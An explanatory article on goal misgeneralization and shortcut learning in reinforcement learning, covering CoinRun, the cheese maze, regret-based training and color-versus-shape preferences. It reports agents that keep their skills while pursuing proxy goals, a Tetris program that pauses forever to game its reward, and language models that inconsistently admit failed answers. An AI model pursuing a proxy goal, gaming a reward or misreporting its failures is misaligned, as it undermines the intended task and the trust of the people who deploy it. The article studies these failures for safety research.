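# Why reinforcement learning policies succeed in training on features that fail in deployment

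## How a policy can earn full reward from the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots, driving systems and chatbots. They supply a score rather than the right decision for each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until the score is high. Different ways of deciding can produce the same high score, and some of them stop working outside the situations in which the program learned.

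Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent makes decisions, and its environment is everything it deals with. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or a patient's latest blood pressure, and takes an action. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one complete run, such as one level of a game, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many systems discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so quicker routes score slightly better. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

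In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, runs an episode and then changes the parameters θ as follows (leaving discounting aside):

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely in similar situations if a high return followed it, and less likely if a negative return did.

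This formula uses only the action, the observation and the reward, not the reason the action was right. Suppose an agent in a maze turns left, toward the reward, and the floor happens to be sand. The update strengthens whatever computation in the network produced "left", whether it responded to the reward or to the sand.

### Two selections, one of them unrecorded

A feature is any property of the observation or its history that a policy could use, such as an object's position, a color, or a word in a prompt. A policy relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its actions. A spurious feature predicts reward or the right action in training but does not determine it, so the link can break. Whether it breaks depends on the training distribution, which is the situations the system encounters while learning and how often each occurs, and the deployment distribution, which is the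 situations it encounters in use and how often each occurs.

The phrase "feature selection" can mean two things. The first is the designer's choice of what goes into training, such as which levels a game generator produces, which variables the agent can observe, or which hospital records make up the data. Many game environments build a new level at random for every episode, and Murphy points out that the agent then has to cope with a whole family of levels instead of memorizing one. But if the generator shuffles the walls and always puts the reward in the same corner, the corner perfectly predicts reward. When an agent learns from fixed records, it cannot try an action and see what follows, and Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that this makes it more vulnerable to spurious correlations. An agent can also create correlations by always behaving the same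 way.

The other selection happens during training, when the learning algorithm settles on some of the available features without recording which ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) separates the "shortcut opportunities" in an image classifier's dataset from the way the network combines features into a decision rule. The network's tendency to use some features over others would be harmless if a designer removed every shortcut opportunity, but in practice some always remain, so this tendency matters a great deal.

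These preferences are only partly known. Researchers usually suspect a preference for simple features, and there is now a proof for one small network. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network that classifies strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is useful without the other. The third entry is a shortcut that, on its own, matches the label in nearly all training examples. Gradient training picks up the third entry first, and exponentially fast. By then the network classifies most examples correctly by a comfortable margin, so the gradients shrink and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees, even with roughly the amount of data that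 would teach the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires a correlation so extreme that the share of contrary examples shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule too, without forgetting the shortcut. The network is also a classifier, not a reinforcement learning policy, so it is only a model of the mechanism. Still, ordinary gradient descent produces the bias toward the easy feature without anything in the set-up designed to create it.

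### 9.8 against 5

Suppose a policy gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target and nothing otherwise. One policy goes to the target, and another goes to a floor mark that is usually under the target. In 2% of training episodes the mark is somewhere else, and the policy that follows it gets no reward, so its average return in training is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. In deployment the mark and the target are apart in half of all episodes, and its average return drops to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The policy that goes to the target gets 10 in both training and deployment.

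| Policy | Training (2% disagreement) | Deployment (50% disagreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target | 10 | 10 |
| Goes to the mark | 9.8 | 5 |
| Goes to the target but stumbles in 2% of episodes | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The third row is included because a training score of 9.8 does not look suspicious. A clumsy policy that aims for the target can also score 9.8, so an engineer cannot tell from the score which of the two she has. Watching the agent may not help either, because there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the mark and the target are in the same place in all of 50 training episodes.

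Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this situation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call an outcome like "reach the mark" a proxy goal when it coincides with the rewarded outcome in training and the policy pursues it instead of the rewarded one. The two goals require different behavior in a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels; in the example, α is 0.02 and β is 0.5. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so they assume that it stops at some policy within a tolerance ε of the best average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal counts as near-optimal in training. In deployment, that policy falls short of the best average return by more than β × C, where C is a threshold for how much return a policy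 can lose by pursuing the proxy goal in a level where the goals differ.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in small mazes, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse pursued the proxy goal in two of the three tasks until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% in the worked example would therefore have been enough in only one of the three tasks.

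They also tried letting an adversary pick the training levels, favoring those where the policy fell furthest below the best achievable return. In a task where the cheese usually lay in one corner, placing it elsewhere in 1% of levels was then enough to teach the policy to find the cheese. One such method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task, where its estimates of the best achievable return were wrong. Overall, the rare levels that break the usual pattern seem to contain enough information but get too little weight from ordinary averaging.

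If the mark and the target always coincide in training, reweighting the episodes cannot distinguish them. Both policies earn exactly 10 in every episode, so the gradient favors neither, however long training continues. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrated that policies can visit the same states and take the same actions while depending on different features. Ensembles of these policies held up better under changed conditions than single policies did, which suggests that the hidden differences matter.

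### What a held-out test misses and an intervention test catches

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, on levels or data that the designer kept out of training. This catches memorization, because a policy that has learned the layout of particular mazes will fail in new ones. But if the new mazes come from the same generator, the mark and the target disagree in 2% of them too. The policy that follows the mark then scores 9.8 again, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of that score more precise.

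Geirhos and colleagues made the same point with a toy classifier for pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed. A classifier could have passed the first test using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

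In an intervention test, the tester changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and records how the policy's behavior changes. In the worked example, the tester moves the target but not the mark, and only the policy that follows the target changes course.

Deng and colleagues use scurvy to explain the difference between observing a variable and setting it. One can look at sailors who choose to eat fruit and measure what fraction are healthy, or one can make every sailor eat fruit and measure again. The two fractions may differ, because sailors who choose fruit may differ from the rest in other ways. The first is P(healthy | fruit), an ordinary conditional probability, and the second is P(healthy | do(fruit)). The do-operator means that someone sets the variable directly, so it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

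*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) applied this to trained agents. The agents moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated which arm held the pill, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The researchers first observed both agents in the kinds of mazes A had trained in, without intervening. When the pill was on the left, both went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then set the pill's position at random, independently of the floor. Under do(pill = left), B still went left with probability 0.996, but A went left with probability 0.536.

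The 0.536 is what we would expect from an agent that ignores the pill. A almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, and the intervention makes the two floors equally likely, so the average is near one half. When the floor was set by hand instead, A's choice followed it with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.987, while B's stayed close to chance (0.515 and 0.497).

Moving the pill showed that A did not rely on it, but not what A relied on instead. To find that out, the researchers had to think of the floor as a candidate, and Déletang and colleagues concede that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than ruling one out. A grid maze has only a handful of candidate features, while a camera image has thousands. When the policy treats patients, researchers also cannot reset the episode and change one variable.

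### Lost skill or wrong goal

A drop from 10 to 5 has two possible explanations. In a capability failure, the policy no longer acts competently in the new situations and may walk into walls or get stuck. In goal misgeneralization, the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including an agent that dodges every obstacle in a video game but runs past the coin it was supposed to collect.

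The average return does not show whether an agent has lost its skills or is using them to pursue the wrong goal, so someone has to look at the episodes that earned nothing. An agent that travels efficiently to the mark and stops there can still navigate. Langosco and colleagues consider pursuing the wrong goal the more dangerous failure, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. They suggest that this failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition is unusual. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that uses simpler features than the real goal or is achieved more often.

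### Roots in supervised learning

Researchers knew most of this from supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples, before anyone studied it in agents. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues collected cases under the name "shortcut learning". Shortcuts are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One classifier recognized cows by the grass around them. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia based on how common it was there.

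Their passage on reinforcement learning includes a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. That fault is somewhat different, because the program exploited a badly written reward, while the policy in the worked example follows the wrong feature even though its reward is correct.

In the same year, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) supplied a second idea. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β (unrelated to the β above) and the length of infection D. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, which is the same for countless pairs of β and D. These pairs fit the early data equally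 well but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic records of a mostly British population. The predictors performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied widely on non-British people. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

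D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from a structural conflict, in which the best possible training score requires the spurious feature. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles reflect a doctor's judgment that the image alone may not contain, so a classifier that ignores them scores worse. There is no such conflict for the policy that follows the mark on the floor, because a policy that goes to the target does at least as well in training, but the training procedure may fail to produce it.

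Later work on remedies has had mixed results. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) retested several correction methods on image classifiers. They also reported that research groups use different names for the same problem and mostly cite their own work. Many methods need labels showing which examples contain the shortcut, and such labels rarely exist. Counterfactual knowledge distillation gave the most consistent results. It adds minimally altered images that would flip the classifier's decision to the training data, which amounts to building the intervention into training.

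Delzer and Bender also found that choosing among corrected models is difficult. Validation data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so they include few contrary examples. If 2% of a 200-example validation set were contrary, about four examples would determine which model looks free of the shortcut.

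## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. The layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

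Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far one update can move the policy. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

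*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about an early version of the work, describes the training game as ordinary CoinRun, so this correlation was already in the benchmark and wasn't added for the experiment. The benchmark's usual test didn't reveal the problem because it draws new levels from the same generator, which also puts the coin at the right end.

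### The invisible coin

A policy that ignores coins will still run into some of them on its way. To measure this, Langosco and colleagues recorded how often an agent touched a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and ten training runs. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it is about right to say that it ignored the coin, though this would be a slight exaggeration for Langosco's agents.

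When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and a larger share of such levels reduced the failure further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the chart as showing a drop to about a third, and also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew. The suggested explanation was that these agents had learned something more complicated than running right but were not yet good at it.

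Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every level. Their generator places coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin had three possible positions, only one of which was the very end. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, including stretches where they had never seen one. The designer apparently does not have to cover every position, as long as the coin is not reliably at the end of the level.

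### Cheese, keys and chests

The failure was harder to correct in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect proxy. One possible reason is that going to that region first and then looking for the cheese works well while the region is small.

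jbkjr and Langosco had guessed that agents learn "go right" and "go to the corner" because both are simple in terms of movement. adamShimi objected that finding the corner of a maze is much more complex than always moving right. The objection seems fair: a maze takes route-finding whatever the target is, so simple movement explains CoinRun better than it explains the mouse. Nor does a proxy have to be a place. In a variant where the target moved around in training, the mouse usually followed its color.

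In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy is a step toward the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the top right corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

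Langosco and colleagues suggest that picking up keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it happened more often. Unlike the coin's position, the number of keys never matched the reward perfectly in training. A policy that collected keys and sometimes visited chests did well when chests were plentiful.

### The actor and the critic disagree

PPO trains two outputs on top of one shared network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. Where REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return Gₜ, PPO uses an estimate of how much better things went than the critic predicted. The critic therefore shapes what the actor learns, but as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use it to choose actions. The actor's choices can differ from those the critic's estimates would favor.

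To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A high estimate at the end of a level was correct in training, because the agent always received the reward there.

The actor could still have learned either to run right or to run to the wall. The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out which. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, around step 35, but the agent kept going.

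Describing this network as having learned one goal is therefore misleading. The reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates followed the wall, and the actor moved right. In training, these always led to the same place. "It is trying to reach the end of the level" was a fair summary of the agent's behavior until someone built a level that continued past its apparent end. An engineer who examined the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would get the wrong answer, and Langosco and colleagues warn that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

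It can still be useful to describe an agent's behavior in terms of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular colored shapes in mazes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair in which the agent could choose either object. Using three quarters of the pairs, they fitted one score per object for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, even though nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

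### A formal definition

Videos of an agent running past a coin are persuasive, but they leave "acting toward a goal" undefined. Langosco and colleagues propose a definition that uses only behavior. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path an agent takes through its environment. According to one explanation, the path comes from an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. According to the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without regard to any goal. Since nobody knows which R or which d is responsible, each explanation averages over all candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

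p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. The terms of the first sum also show which goals best fit the path.

The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was considered an equally plausible goal beforehand. An "agent" headed for its goal but took some random steps, while a "device" reacted only to the kind of square in front of it. The researchers scripted four kinds of path. In the middle columns of the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

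| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path reaches the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

An agent that runs to the coin's old position gets no reward but clearly looks goal-directed, so its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. Wandering counts as a capability failure, although the two explanations are fairly similar.

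This confirms that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but the researchers had written the paths to be clear cases and did not use a trained network. They also acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose a useful set of prior plausibilities for goals, and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments. The division into agents and devices also doesn't suit some systems, such as a group of agents. For CoinRun, they settled for showing that a plausible proxy goal existed.

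The definition also does not exclude cases where a goal-directed policy earns little reward because the new task is beyond its abilities. Shah and colleagues try to rule these out by requiring that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. They call this account of capability provisional. Their version covers any learning system and does not require an internal representation of a goal.

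### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that another team had built. It had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. In training, a partner often accompanied it and always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

The researchers then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this partner around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than random movement would have. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. Training never rewarded the agent for following, but it did include a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent.

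When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. This capability failure was much less harmful, since an agent that does nothing scores around zero. The comparison supports the earlier claim that a skilled policy with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one.

In another of their examples, only the episode length changed. An agent on a grid earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

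Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are not evidence of how common it is in practice. The agent with the bad guide is better evidence because its builders were not trying to make it fail.

### Regret instead of average return

More varied training helped in CoinRun, in the maze and on the monster grid, but someone had to know what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted training to find the important levels by itself, with an adversary that chooses levels where the policy has high regret. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ, which is its average discounted reward there. The regret of π is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

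G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

For a distribution of levels Λ, V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are averages over its levels. The goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest V(π; Λ_train). The goal of minimax regret training is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where an adversary picks the distribution that maximizes each policy's regret.

Suppose a mouse trains on 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one. In every maze the shortest route to the cheese takes 15 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the best possible return is 0.86. One policy goes straight to the cheese. Another always finds the cheese but wastes two steps, which reduces its return to 0.84. A third goes straight to the corner and stays there.

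| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese | 0.860 | 0 |
| To the cheese, wasting two steps | 0.843 | 0.02 |
| Straight to the corner | 0.859 | 0.86 |

Going to the corner earns an almost perfect average return, higher than that of the slower mouse that always finds the cheese, but its largest regret is by far the worst. An adversary choosing mazes to maximize regret would therefore present the odd maze repeatedly. If that maze made up half of training, the corner policy's average return would fall to 0.43, and the updates would push strongly against it.

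The theorem about ordinary training can now be put in symbols. As before, α and β are the shares of training and deployment levels in which the two goals require different behavior, ε is the tolerance, and C is the loss threshold. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both of these:

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

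The proof is similar to the example. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that follows the proxy loses at most 1 per level on a fraction α of the training levels and nothing on the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that every policy π within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret satisfies

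V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

The guarantee is the same no matter how rare the telling levels were in the original training mix. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix. Conversely, only these policies stay within ε of the best return under every possible mix.

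The guarantee depends on strong conditions. The adversary must be able to choose the levels that will occur in deployment, the reward must be correct in those levels, and the agent must see everything relevant. If two levels look identical but require different actions, any policy will have regret in at least one of them, which loosens the bound.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried letting the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it collected were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the ordinary generator. The agents learned little, even about ordinary levels. An adversary that selects levels by accurate regret figures would not favor these impossible mazes, which have zero regret because no policy can reach the cheese.

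*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that regret, which measures performance against the best possible, does not separate disappointing results from harmful ones. It defines a result as harmful when it is worse than if no agent had been deployed. By that standard, a missed coin in CoinRun is only a lost opportunity, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert scored well below what it would have by standing still.

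### What the adversary found and missed

In practice, no adversary can search every possible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that keep a collection of 4,096 high-regret levels and repeatedly train the policy on them. Prioritized level replay collects levels only from the ordinary generator. ACCEL also makes altered copies of levels in its collection, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Both methods require the best possible return in each level, which the researchers either computed exactly or estimated as the highest return the agent had achieved there.

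ACCEL with exact regret worked best. It performed well in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, while ordinary training had needed between 1% and 10% of levels to do so. The performance of the weaker combinations dropped more as these levels became rarer. The researchers also tested some of the policies in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Several policies failed to collect the cheese when it was in certain positions.

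Only ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so the highest recorded return stays low, and so does the estimated regret. The adversary therefore does not select the levels that would correct the policy. Calculating regret exactly avoids this problem, but it requires comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is possible only because the mazes are small.

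Longer training was a poor substitute for adversarial training. In the task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that sought the dish if one level in 1,000 placed the cheese and dish apart and training continued past 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The adversarial runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40, but still far less time than the extended ordinary runs.

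The same task shows why no fixed percentage of unusual levels is safe. The researchers had marked the dish in six of the grids that made up the mouse's observation, and the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish in only one grid too, every method did fairly well, even if unusual levels were rare. Making the dish more conspicuous made ordinary training much more vulnerable. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore specific to CoinRun, and a more conspicuous proxy might require more.

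If the cheese was in the corner in every training level, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits were allowed to move the cheese, which means the designer had already listed the cheese's position among the things that may change. A readable policy can sometimes show what is missing from that list. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy for a small grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that the policy had not learned the general task. Such trees are much easier to read than a network that plays from pixels.

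Most work since then has concentrated on estimating regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimation as a fundamental challenge, because the adversary may favor levels where the agent does badly by chance and overlook informative ones. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews alternatives, including PAIRED and FARR. PAIRED trains a rival policy to show what return is possible, but the rival can end up with nothing to learn from. FARR trains a near-optimal policy for every setting it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when tasks are slow to learn. Better estimates would be valuable because, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the policy must be able to solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and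 neither the policy nor the adversary can improve against the other.

The timing of the corrective levels also matters. Brown and Young trained most of their agents toward one object for 3 million steps and then toward another for 3 million more. The agents still favored features of the first object, even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to favor it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent that has learned to run right might likewise keep part of that habit after retraining with moved coins, which is a reason to vary the coin's position from the start.

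## Colored shapes in a maze: which feature an agent follows

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, agents learned to go to a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the target, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random spot in every training level, so the agent had to recognize it by sight. It could do so by color or by shape, and training rewarded both equally.

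For the test, the researchers replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The training target had always been both yellow and a line, so this choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

### Three color channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the line is often missing from the image the agent receives in this test. The game draws a 512 by 512 pixel image and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. So in many levels, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

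The researchers built a simpler maze, five squares wide with no dead ends, in which both shapes stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

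The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, and most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. If the agents had simply been looking for yellow, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores an image. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

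| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that learned to find the target in the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects, and its choice may depend on shape. An agent that uses the red channel goes to the gem when the line is green, and its choice may depend on shape when the line is red.

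To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently also learned something about shape.

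Another result does not fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one color channel, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

### The same training with a different seed

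The agents within each of these groups differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's initial parameters and the levels it trains on. Two agents could be equally good at finding the yellow line and still make opposite choices in the test. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same effect, which they called underspecification, in supervised learning.

Some preferences were rare. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. A developer who trains one agent, or even 20, would probably never see such a case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that an explanation of one agent's behavior may not hold for an agent retrained with another seed.

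Larger networks vary in a similar way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers on objects that matched an example in either shape or color. The classifiers mostly favored shape, but how strongly they favored it varied greatly between seeds, even though they classified ordinary images about equally well.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that solve arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers measured how often a model admitted that its attempt had failed. Across 20 training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects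 only rounding, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%.

They then did the same with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When training tied it to a marker in the prompt, all 20 runs followed the rule halfway through reinforcement learning and 19 still did at the end. As in the maze, chance seems to determine much of the behavior that training doesn't specify, although admitting failure is not a choice between two features.

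There are ways to reduce this variation. Feng and colleagues penalized a model for drifting from its starting policy on failed answers, which made admissions much more consistent but lowered the small models' puzzle scores. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making consistency between training runs a goal in its own right. But consistency alone would not make the agents choose the feature the designer wanted.

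### A ranking of 24 objects

Testing only two objects makes it hard to tell a general preference for color from a preference for one particular gem. Brown and Young tested far more combinations. Their mazes were eight squares wide, and each object filled a 16-by-16-pixel square. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for all other steps.

The training goals combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, which could be any red or black object, producing another 96 agents. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. An extended set of 298 also includes agents that trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes to make 24 objects.

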